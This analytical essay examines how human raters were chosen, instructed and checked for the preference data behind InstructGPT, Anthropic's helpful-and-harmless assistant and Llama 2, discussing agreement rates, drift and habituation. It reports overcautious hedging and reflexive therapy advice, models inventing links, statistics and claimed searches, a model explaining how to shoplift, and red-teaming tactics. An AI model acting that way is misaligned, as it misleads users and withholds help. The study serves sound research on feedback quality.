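The excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. For labeling the training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above both truth and harmlessness. The researchers say that truth and harmlessness are what they "really care about", but putting those first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later work because the acceptable level of risk differs between applications, and because a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

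Under the training priority, a rater who had looked up the false citation in the tenant's letter could still have ranked Answer A first. Another rater might have reasoned that a letter citing a made-up law helps nobody. The correct reading would depend on the wording of the training instructions, which is not public. OpenAI lists two instruction documents for the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One covers the final evaluations and the other covers the labeling of toxic text.

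The researchers kept changing the training instructions, so any copy would show only one version. They amended confusing or inconsistent passages and revised the tags as they worked out what they wanted to measure. For example, raters at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this tag because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text, and instead asked about narrower features such as violent content.

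Inconsistencies in the published toxicity instructions seem to be left over from this kind of revision. The instructions introduce a scale from 0 to 2 for how naturally an answer continues a text, but then define it as 1 to 7. Later they treat a score of 2 as a plausible continuation, although it would be close to the worst score on the 1 to 7 scale.

The rankings used to train InstructGPT did not follow the excerpt's rule that truth outranks helpfulness, so anyone who reads the excerpt as the source of the model's reward will misjudge what the training did. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested several methods. This answer fails the excerpt's standard, and a reader might conclude that raters had ignored their instructions or that the reward model had learned their choices incorrectly. The researchers' simpler explanation is that they had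 prioritized helpfulness in the training data. A reader might also wrongly credit the excerpt's rule for InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up information.

InstructGPT's habit of hedging may come partly from the instructions given to raters. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have favored hedged answers, which would have trained the reward model to favor them too. The published excerpt of the instructions does not mention rewarding humility, and the researchers did not test their explanation by changing the instruction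 and retraining. If the explanation is correct, raters can give a model a telltale habit by following their instructions. More experienced raters would not necessarily be better at penalizing such a habit, because they would have been told to reward it.

In the final evaluations, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 model 85±3% of the time. The change of priorities makes this result more informative, because the raters were using a stricter standard than the one that had shaped the reward, so the model was not just scoring well on its own training criterion. On many prompts, though, GPT-3 hardly attempted the task, and InstructGPT would have won under either set of priorities. The same team of raters also produced the training data, and the researchers report no check of how well people who had put helpfulness first throughout training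 could reverse that order for the evaluations.

Lambert (2023) based part of the short rater guide in *Comparison Labeling Instructions* on the evaluation text, but asked raters only which of two answers was more helpful.

### Raters who had not passed the tests

The researchers hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and used none of their work for training. These "held-out" raters agreed with one another on 77.3±1.3% of comparisons, while the screened raters who had produced the training data agreed on 72.6±1.5%. Ouyang and colleagues give the margins as 95% confidence intervals, so the difference is 4.7 points, give or take about 2, which is too large for sampling noise to explain.

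If both groups had judged the same items and made independent errors, the formula for the agreement rate would imply that the unscreened raters chose correctly slightly more often, 87% of the time compared with 84%. Screening is unlikely to have made raters worse, and there are several other possible explanations for the figures.

The two groups may have judged different material. Most of the training comparisons were between answers from supervised models, which probably resembled one another because the models had learned from the same example answers. The held-out raters took part in the evaluations, which also included answers from GPT-3, and it is easy to tell a good answer from one that ignores the question. Agreement depends heavily on how similar the answers are. In the 2020 summarization project, it was lower when both summaries came from a reinforcement-trained policy. Ouyang and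 colleagues do not say which items they used to calculate either agreement rate.

Differences in instructions could have had a similar effect. If the figure for the training raters pools labels from different stages of the project, some raters may have disagreed because they followed different versions of the guidelines. The held-out raters, who joined for the evaluations, may have worked from a single version.

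The screening was also meant to find people who noticed sensitive content and, between them, knew about a range of cultural groups. Raters tagged only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. Even if screening raised agreement on those prompts by 20 points, a very large effect, overall agreement would rise by only 1.4 points, about the size of the margin of error. A team chosen for its range of backgrounds might even agree less often than a more uniform one.

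The paper does not report how often the screened and held-out raters each agreed with the researchers, which is what the ranking test measured, or how well each group flagged sensitive content. These comparisons would have tested the screening directly. The paper also does not report how many held-out raters there were, whether they went through onboarding, or whether they could ask questions in the chat room. If they had the same onboarding as everyone else, comparing the two groups isolates the effect of selection. If they had none, their agreement suggests that people can judge these answers fairly consistently from written instructions alone.

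The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the tastes of the 40 raters whose feedback trained it. It also suggests that developers may not need an elaborate entry test for raters if they only want to know which of two very different models people prefer. The result is much weaker evidence about subtle faults, which both groups may miss.

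To cross-validate the reward model, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had been the test group once. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as another rater's choice would have (72.6%). For raters in the held-out group, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Because the held-out raters had also passed the screening, this small drop cannot show whether people outside the selected team shared its standard.

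### Clear instructions, some repetition and no record of tenure

All 19 raters who answered the survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 agreed strongly. The training raters still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. People can understand a rule and apply it differently, especially if it depends on whether an answer is "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful". Eighteen of the 19 found the work enjoyable, and 17 thought the pay was fair.

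Six of the 19 respondents (31.6%) agreed that the task was repetitive, though none agreed strongly. Another six were neutral and seven (36.8%) disagreed. Repetition may encourage habituation, so it is mildly reassuring that most respondents did not call the task repetitive. But more than half the team did not respond, and boredom is a poor measure of habituation, because a rater can enjoy the variety of prompts and still stop noticing a phrase that appears in every third answer.

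Ouyang and colleagues do not report how long each rater worked on the project, and the size of the dataset gives only a rough idea of how much each one read. The reward model's training and validation sets contain about 51,000 prompts. If 40 raters shared them equally and each prompt went to one rater, each ranked nearly 1,300 sets of answers. With four to nine answers per set, each rater would have read between 5,000 and 11,500 answers, not counting the final evaluations. A similar estimate for the 2020 project gives at most 3,600 summaries per rater.

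Most of the answers that InstructGPT's raters read would have come from supervised models, which imitated examples largely written by the raters themselves. Only some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so a rater could have had a lot of practice with model text in general but fairly little with the telltale patterns that reinforcement learning produced.

Press reports suggest that some raters did this kind of work for a long time. Slashdot's *ChatGPT is Powered by $15-an-Hour Contractors* reposted part of an NBC News profile of Alexej Savreux, who has the same name as one of the raters thanked in the InstructGPT paper. The News International reported that Savreux and other contractors had spent "countless hours" in recent years improving ChatGPT's answers. If he is the same person, at least one rater worked on more than InstructGPT, but the reports do not say how long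 he worked on any one task.

Ouyang and colleagues also do not report a check for drift comparable to the anchor comparisons of 2020. Such a check would have been harder to interpret on this project because the instructions changed. If raters had become harsher toward hedging halfway through, for example, the cause could have been their growing experience or a revised paragraph in the guidelines. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to have the same raters rate the same answers at intervals, using one unchanged version of the instructions.

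## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data: raters left to their own judgment

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers, but Anthropic left far more to its raters in a project from the same period. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant on the choices of people who mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers wanted to test training methods, not to define good behavior, and hoped that varied data from a crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset they had checked more closely. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) count more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on the data.

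### Two tasks in the same chat window

A rater wrote a message to the model, read two replies, chose one and carried on the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Raters picked their own topics, so they usually judged replies that nobody else had seen.

In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, and the other reply counted as the better one in training. Raters also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally.

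Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe the red-teaming side in more detail. They gave raters a short list of sample topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stay on one topic per conversation. They did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective.

Raters interpreted the word very differently. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into topics and found racist language, theft, drugs, violence and invasions of privacy, but also harmless questions, such as what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. They then labeled about 4,200 replies that the dataset marks as less harmful. Only 11.8% were what one would want from a safe assistant, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful, and 44.5%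 were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question.

The raters may still have chosen well. When both replies are harmful, one has to count as better, and each conversation continued from the worse reply. But a reward model trained on such pairs has few good answers to learn from. At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attribute this partly to having raters pick the worse reply, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. They had also found that raters sometimes got confused and made errors when they had to provoke the model while choosing its least harmful reply.

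### Chosen for their writing

The researchers recruited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, by judging how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not check whether these workers chose the same replies as researchers would. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies.

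Workers who passed these spot checks joined a "select" group that stayed on throughout the project. The group grew to around 30 people, about half from MTurk and half from Upwork. The researchers talked to them daily in a Slack channel, where they announced tasks, gave guidance and discussed difficult cases. A second group of MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming, on a less regular schedule. Ganguli and colleagues count 324 red-teamers, but about 50 of them carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 conversations each.

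The busiest of the select workers probably read about as much model text as InstructGPT's raters did. The final dataset contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. If 30 people made nearly all of them, each made about 3,900 on average and read about 7,900 replies. The MTurk half of the group usually supplied 80–85% of the weekly data, so its members would have averaged about 6,300 comparisons, or 12,600 replies. The true figures could be lower, because people outside the group made some of the early comparisons, or higher, because weak preferences were discarded.

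### Three layers of instructions

Raters saw a short page of instructions when they opened the interface and could consult it while they worked. The GitHub user jareddk posted the text of such a page, for the helpfulness task, in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The instructions are to treat the AI like a friend or an expert and pick the most helpful and honest reply. The page also includes a warning that the AI may fabricate information and website addresses, with the advice "Fact check it if you can—lying isn't helpful!" Bai and colleagues also quote the phrase about lying, but the wording of the page may have changed during the project.

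The helpfulness task also linked to an expanded page with worked examples. The researchers wrote there that the most common bad behaviors were making up facts, websites and statistics. They asked raters to fact-check plausible claims about anything specific and to be "very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false".

| Model tell | Example on the expanded page | Advice to raters |
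|---|---|---|
| Invented web link | An address for a site with pet advice | Treat any link with great suspicion, since the model has no internet access and often invents sites |
| Invented statistic | 70% of homes with several pets have trouble between the animals | Be suspicious of strong factual claims and statistics |
| Information the model cannot have | A fare of $317 from Dallas to Atlanta | Never reward this |
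| Claim to look something up or ask someone | An offer to ask a colleague | Do not reward this, because the model can do neither |
| Claim to have a family or pets | A son called Cody who is an expert on animals | Empathy is fine, but the model has no life of its own |
| Needless chatter | A request to describe the pets in more detail | The model should ask only for relevant information |

Raters could also read why some replies were good. On the flight question, the researchers approved of a reply that only admitted it couldn't search the internet, but preferred one that also gave a rough price and suggested a search engine. These explanations resemble the feedback in OpenAI's calibration rounds, except that raters read the researchers' judgments without first giving their own.

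If both replies had serious problems, raters were to click one of the small buttons near the middle of the scale. The researchers threw out the weakest preferences, so a rater who noticed an invented source in both replies could keep the pair out of the training data this way.

The third layer was a Slack message with more advanced suggestions, which the researchers sent to select workers partway through the project. For helpfulness, they proposed asking the model to rewrite a text, answer questions about a long document or keep a reply very short. They also suggested asking whether it had a family and encouraging it to admit that it was an AI, which would have given raters practice with a fault described on the expanded page. For red-teaming, they proposed nonsense questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, and suggested treating errors about vital information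 as harmful. If raters followed that last suggestion, "harmful" covered more in their later conversations than in their earlier ones.

Raters were therefore less free than the general description of the project implies. Coyne treats this dataset as one in which raters supply evidence about what people find helpful and harmless. On the expanded page, however, raters are asked to judge honesty by the researchers' standard.

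### Why raters still chose dead links

Bai and colleagues report that, despite the warnings, raters "often prefer responses that include non-functional URLs". They say such links are probably one of the simplest lies to debunk, and that they had not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

"Often" is hard to interpret without a rate. Suppose raters choose the reply with a dead link in 60% of the pairs where only one reply has one. They may be ignoring the link or even rewarding it. They could also be penalizing it, but not enough to outweigh better advice, if the same replies would have won 75% of the time without the link. Telling these cases apart would require showing raters the same replies with and without the link.

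Timing is one possible explanation. The researchers probably wrote the expanded page after seeing the faults it describes, so raters may have made many of their choices before its warnings existed. But if raters had jareddk's version of the basic page from the start, they read a warning about fabricated addresses before their first conversation. Bai and colleagues also describe the preference in the present tense, right after mentioning what they had told raters about lying. This suggests that the preference continued after the warning, though verb tense is weak evidence and the paper doesn't date either page.

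The public helpfulness data could help test this, because it comes from three successive stages of the project. One could count how often raters chose the reply with an invented link at each stage. Many real pages have disappeared since 2022, so checking the links would require web archives. Even a clear drop might be due to changes in the models.

The time it took to check claims is another possible explanation. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. Ganguli and colleagues paid red-teamers on MTurk $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour. At two sets an hour and four turns per conversation, a rater had about 90 seconds per turn to write a message, read both replies and choose one. Checking a medical claim could take several minutes, with no extra pay.

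But opening a link takes only seconds, and a rater who believed the expanded page would not have needed to open the link. The time needed for checking is therefore a better explanation for unchecked statistics than for dead links. A comparison with the Upwork raters, whom Anthropic could pay by the hour, would be a useful test, but Bai and colleagues don't report one.

Raters may also have known about the fault without acting on it. Even a rater who recognizes such a fault must decide how much it matters. The expanded page calls for "overall judgment", so a rater could reasonably conclude that good advice with a useless link was better than bad advice without one. Others may have known the rule but chosen quickly, based on which reply looked more thorough.

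The reward model's scores give a small hint about what raters penalized. On a separate set of test comparisons, the model scored the better reply higher 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three items, all of them failures of honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have done a Google search, names a government website and gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the second reply much higher.

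The expanded page lists claiming to have looked something up as one of the tells, so if raters had consistently penalized such claims, the reward model should have learned to score them lower. However, people wrote both replies, and the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, so it may have misjudged them. The failure is also equally consistent with raters never learning the tell and with raters learning it but giving it too little weight.

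The paper doesn't establish which of these explanations is correct, and all of them may be partly right. Bai and colleagues warn that training will no longer penalize errors properly once they become subtle enough. Their example is an answer on the origin of the word "gaol", with mistakes that most readers could catch only by checking a reference work. The dead links suggest that training can also fail to penalize errors that aren't subtle.

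### Agreement of 63%

The researchers had not selected raters for agreement with them, so they measured agreement afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, researchers and raters chose the same reply about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's projects, including the 2020 summarization project, where the figure was 77%. A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

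If the researchers were right 83% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and everyone's errors were independent, 63% agreement would mean that raters were right about 70% of the time. That estimate may be too low. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Open conversations also have no source text to settle disputes, and two sensible people can want different things from the same chat. But the dataset no longer contained the weakest preferences, which should have removed many of the closest calls.

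The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Some of the disagreement between raters and researchers was therefore probably noise, which a reward model averages out much as the vote of three raters did in OpenAI's summarization data. Averaging would not remove a preference for links that raters shared.

Bai and colleagues found it hard to use "golden labels", test items like Scale AI's benchmark questions but labeled by researchers, because each rater wrote their own conversations. They tried having raters review one another's conversations instead, but agreement between a conversation's writer and its reviewer was a poor guide to the conversation's quality. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so raters who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dismissing people for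 low agreement could have removed some of the most valuable raters. The comparisons also kept changing because the researchers frequently updated the models.

The researchers then considered judging people by how well they reviewed others' conversations. These scores did not match the researchers' own spot checks of how well the same people wrote conversations. The researchers treat the mismatch as a failure of the review scores. Because the measures are so noisy, it is only weak evidence against their conjecture that good writers make good judges, which would predict that good writers also review well.

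The researchers' objections apply to ranking raters by overall agreement. They could have avoided most of the difficulty by occasionally inserting a reply with a known dead link into a rater's conversation and recording whether the rater chose it. This narrower test doesn't require two raters to discuss the same topic or share the same idea of helpfulness.

### What experience may have changed

Bai and colleagues suggest several ways their raters changed, but they measured none of them. They expect that rater quality "probably improved" over the project, partly because the mix of people changed. They also suspect that, because they discouraged repetition, people who had done the task many times turned to more esoteric conversations.

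Raters' expectations may also affect their choices. The researchers compared models using Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 50-point lead about 57%. The gaps between their models were smaller than in a similar experiment the year before. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in how the models picked words, but suggest that raters' expectations may also have changed, since raters had mostly been talking to better models just before the test. After using a good assistant for weeks, a person may find two weaker ones about equally disappointing and choose between them almost at random.

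These remarks are hard to test because the models changed along with the raters. In the last phase of the project, which lasted about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave raters the new versions. A rater in the fifth week had more experience than in the first, but was also judging text from newer models.

Suppose that raters chose replies with invented links 60% of the time in the first week and 45% in the last. They may have learned to distrust links, or the newer policy may have started giving better advice in replies without links, which would produce the same drop even if the raters' habits hadn't changed. Improved writing isn't clear evidence of better raters either, because Bai and colleagues list the model among the things that determine a conversation's quality. Esoteric topics make choices harder, but so do better models,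 because their replies are closer in quality. If raters with higher expectations see little difference between two models, the models may really have become more alike.

The final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices on data from the earliest models, 70% on data from the next stage and 67% on data from the weekly updated models. The researchers conclude from this decline that good replies are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but accuracy would also fall if experienced raters had become less careful or had moved to stranger topics.

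The same uncertainty affects the main evidence for weekly updating. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn from all three stages. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain this preference, but the later comparisons also came from more experienced raters, possibly with fuller instructions. Some Upwork raters could by then edit a reply and submit their version as the better one, although this affected less than 10% of the data from the final stage. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that changes in their workforce complicate the result.

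An anchor comparison like the one in OpenAI's 2020 project would have helped separate the causes. The researchers often had several versions of the policy online at once, so they could have kept one pair of old versions online for all five weeks. If the same people's choices between those two had shifted while the instructions stayed the same, changes in the models could not have been the cause.

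## Llama 2: four entry tests and over a million comparisons

Unlike Anthropic, Meta used agreement with its researchers to select raters for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in July 2023. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four entry tests and a dataset of 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as OpenAI collected for its 2020 summarization project. Meta has not released the comparisons.

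### The tests

1. A timed language test of 50 minutes covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first of its three parts to continue, and then an average score of 4 on the other two.
2. A test of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and included two writing tasks. Candidates had to agree with the team's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing.
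3. A test of 31 questions asked candidates to grade answers and to rank different answers to the same prompt. Team members had answered the questions beforehand, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26.
4. Candidates picked at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote answers to them. The researchers judged whether each answer was good enough to use and required an average above 4.

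Three of the four tests involve writing, so a good judge of answers who wrote poorly would have failed. Meta has not published the questions, so it is unclear whether any included a plausible answer with an invented source. Touvron and colleagues also don't mention showing candidates their mistakes, which OpenAI did in 2020, so the tests as described screen raters but don't calibrate them.

### What 27 out of 31 requires

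To pass the 31-question test, a candidate had to match the team on at least 27 questions, or 87%. That is higher than InstructGPT's soft cutoff of 75%, and higher than the 77% rate at which trained raters matched the researchers on OpenAI's 2020 project. If each answer is independent of the others, a candidate with a 77% chance of matching the team on each question would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would pass about 81% of the time.

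The test questions were probably clearer than ordinary comparisons, because a team writing an answer key would likely drop questions on which its own members disagreed. Meta could instead have found people who thought unusually like its team, but this seems less likely. If the questions were clearer, people who passed could be relied on to agree with the team on clear cases, but might still differ from it on close ones.

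A high pass mark also favors candidates who share the team's errors. If the team had overlooked invented sources in three questions and ranked the wrong answer first each time, a candidate who looked up the sources would disagree with the team on all three and could pass with at most one more mismatch. A candidate who trusted the sources would agree with the team on all three. This matters less if raters only stand in for the designers, the role Coyne calls extension, but such a test is a poor way to find people who notice what the designers missed.

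### Rules for writers and rules for raters

Meta collected both demonstrations, which are example answers for the first stage of training, and comparisons from people. Its most detailed published instructions are for demonstrations. Writers had to give informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless answers, and to put harmlessness first if a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. They had to avoid promoting crime, dangerous behavior, abuse or sexually explicit content.

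A team of content managers then reviewed the work. They approved an answer if it fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt, contained no language errors and avoided the forbidden content. They could fix small problems, but had to reject answers that needed major changes and write feedback on how to improve them. The criteria did not include accuracy, so a well-written answer with a false statistic could have met all of them, even though the writers' instructions asked for truthful answers.

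In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers disclose, Chalkidis (2025) interprets the entry tests as concerning demonstrations and says it is unknown whether they also applied to the raters who made comparisons. In Chalkidis's reading, the review also seems to cover only demonstrations.

Chalkidis is probably right about the review. Its criteria suit written text, and grammar, for example, doesn't apply to a choice between two answers. At one minute each, reviewing all the comparisons would also have taken about 23,600 hours, or 42 people working full-time for 14 weeks, while reviewing the 27,540 demonstrations would have taken about 460 hours.

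It is less clear whether the raters who compared answers took the entry tests. Touvron and colleagues say they used the tests to select people for "our different data collection tasks", and two of the tests include ranking answers, which people who only write demonstrations don't need to do. So at least some of the comparison raters probably took them.

Touvron and colleagues also warn that different vendors and annotation platforms can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". They make this remark about demonstrations too. They name no vendors and give no figures, so the cause could have been recruitment, preparation, pay or something else. They argue elsewhere that people differ more when they write answers than when they compare them. If so, the choice of vendor may matter less for comparisons, but they don't report testing this.

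The published guidelines for comparisons deal mostly with safety. Raters wrote prompts about three kinds of risk: crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine. They tried to provoke the model with tactics such as false premises, role play and deliberate misspellings. The best answer would first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. The researchers revised these guidelines as they found new risks.

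The paper defines helpfulness for comparisons in one sentence, as how well an answer fulfills the request and provides the requested information. It includes no rule for rating a helpful answer that might be false, and no warning like the one Anthropic gave its raters about invented sources.

### Four strengths of preference

A rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. To make the answers differ, the researchers drew them from two versions of the model and varied the randomness of the word choice. The rater then marked the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

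Raters judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, because detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe. In the safety task, they tried to provoke an unsafe answer and then chose the safer of two answers, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had chosen the more harmful one. Only the chosen answer was safe in 18% of the safety comparisons, both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The researchers excluded comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed that people would also prefer the safer answer.

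Anthropic had ignored the strength of a preference once it had discarded the weakest ones. Meta used it in training, by adding a margin m to the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest grade. With a margin of 3, the reward model had to score the preferred answer 3 points higher than the other to get a loss of 0.69, the same loss a tie would give without a margin. The margin improved accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average.

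The margin makes training sensitive to how strictly raters grade their preferences. A rater who becomes reluctant to call anything "significantly better" may still choose the same answers as before, but the reward model will learn smaller differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

The reward models predicted strong preferences far better than weak ones. The table shows the percentage of raters' choices that each final model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

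| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety comparisons | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness comparisons | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The low averages suggest strong preferences were fairly uncommon. If more than a quarter of the safety pairs had been rated "significantly better", the safety model's average would have been above 64.5%, even if every other pair had been in the weakest group.

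The 94.3% measures how well the reward model matched confident raters, not whether those raters were right. The final evaluations provide some evidence that presentation influenced raters. Touvron and colleagues found that on some factual questions, Llama 2 and ChatGPT both answered correctly, but raters preferred Llama 2's answer for its style.

### Why raters became less sure

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It kept updating the models that wrote the answers, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on text from a newer policy. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, as more raters joined and the existing ones worked faster.

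Touvron and colleagues don't report how many raters there were or how long each one stayed. If a comparison took three minutes, which is a guess, and everyone worked 40 hours a week, the first batch would have needed 7 raters, the seventh 105 and the last 312. About two thirds of the raters in the last week would have joined in the second half of the project. Raters got faster over time, so their number grew less than in this estimate, but many of those who made the later comparisons had probably been rating for only a few weeks.

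A chart in the paper's appendix shows that, over successive batches, raters marked a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and a shrinking share "significantly better". The researchers call the rise dramatic and attribute the shift to better models, which made it harder to choose between two equally good answers.

Other results in the paper support this explanation. In the final evaluations, raters agreed less with one another when the two models they compared had similar win rates. Training also made Llama 2 more likely to repeat the same answer to a factual question, even at settings meant to produce variety, so later pairs may have differed less in content as well as in quality.

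But the prompts and the length of the texts changed too. The researchers asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and people may be less sure about answers to hard questions. The average comparison, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, the word pieces that models process. Raters who were tired or short of time may have marked "unsure" because they hadn't read both answers closely enough to find a difference.

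Habituation could have had the same effect. Suppose two answers give equally good advice about a carpet stain, but one includes an invented link. In the second week, a rater notices the link and marks the other answer as "better". By the twelfth week, the rater has seen hundreds of such links and no longer notices them, so the two answers look about equal and the rater marks the difference as negligible.

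A rater who has learned to spot faults might also become less sure. If both answers cite invented sources, a newcomer may strongly prefer the one with the more impressive-looking citation, while an experienced rater who distrusts both citations sees little difference between them. A rise in "unsure" ratings could therefore occur whether raters are getting worse, getting better or not changing.

Meta could have told the main explanations apart by repeating some comparisons and adding a few with deliberate faults. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

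| Cause of the rise in "unsure" ratings | Early pairs, shown again to the same raters | New pairs, shown to both veterans and newcomers | Pairs in which one answer has a familiar planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer answers or harder prompts | Same ratings as before | Both groups equally unsure | Raters still clearly prefer the sound answer |
| Tired raters | Less sure, mostly late in a shift | Veterans less sure if tiredness builds up over weeks | Less sure, as on other pairs |
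| Habituation | Less sure where a familiar fault had decided the choice | Veterans less sure where one answer has a familiar fault | Preference for the sound answer weakens |

The analysis would require each rater's identity and start date, the time of each judgment and the model version behind each answer, none of which Touvron and colleagues publish. They held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so they could also have checked whether raters' confident choices stayed equally predictable over the 14 weeks, but the accuracies in the paper are calculated across all batches together.

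Rater identities and timestamps proved useful in a much smaller project that involved no changing models. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa (*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, 2026). Agreement beyond chance (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of inattention. Agreement was not noticeably lower on longer tweets or on those less clearly identifiable as Setswana, so harder items seem an unlikely cause of the decline. But these measures of difficulty are crude and would miss irony, for example.

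Agreement also seemed to depend on scheduling. When all three students labeled a tweet within a minute, κ was 0.98, but when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The gaps between labels grew in the later batches, some of which coincided with university tests and deadlines. This is a correlation among three people, and the researchers could not have found it without timestamps.

Repeating items tests for drift more directly, but detecting a small change takes many repeats. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged text from research papers, and each saw 80 items a second time without being told. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Among that annotator's 80 repeats, though, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, too few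 to confirm a change of standard. The items came in random order, so drift would have affected every type of text alike. Meta's raters, like Anthropic's, saw the newer models' answers later, so drift would not have affected all models' answers equally.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its next generation of models only on pairs where raters marked one answer "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs with similar answers. The researchers also handled some typical model habits themselves, using rules to remove or rebalance training examples with too many emojis, exclamation points or apologies. Discarding weak preferences removes many near-random choices, but it also means that the remaining pairs depend on how raters use the scale. If raters have grown used to invented links and mark a sound answer only "slightly better" than one containing such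 a link, the pair is discarded, and the reward model can't learn from that pair that the link was a fault.

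## Guidelines published with open models and datasets since 2023

Meta published much less about its raters for Llama 3 than it had for Llama 2, and other large developers have also become less open. Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions about how developers collect and use human feedback. Developers mostly describe the rating task, such as whether raters compare two answers or rank several, and rarely explain how they select and train the raters. Nearly all the detail comes from the projects of 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis found nothing about how raters were hired or prepared for GPT-4 and its successors, Gemma or Qwen. Anthropic discloses little about the raters for Claude 3 and 4 beyond the fact that outside platforms engage and manage them.

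The lack of published detail doesn't mean that raters now get less preparation. Chalkidis suggests that developers may be protecting trade secrets, may have little new to report about human feedback, or may have turned to other topics such as reasoning. Developers also increasingly use feedback from models instead of people.

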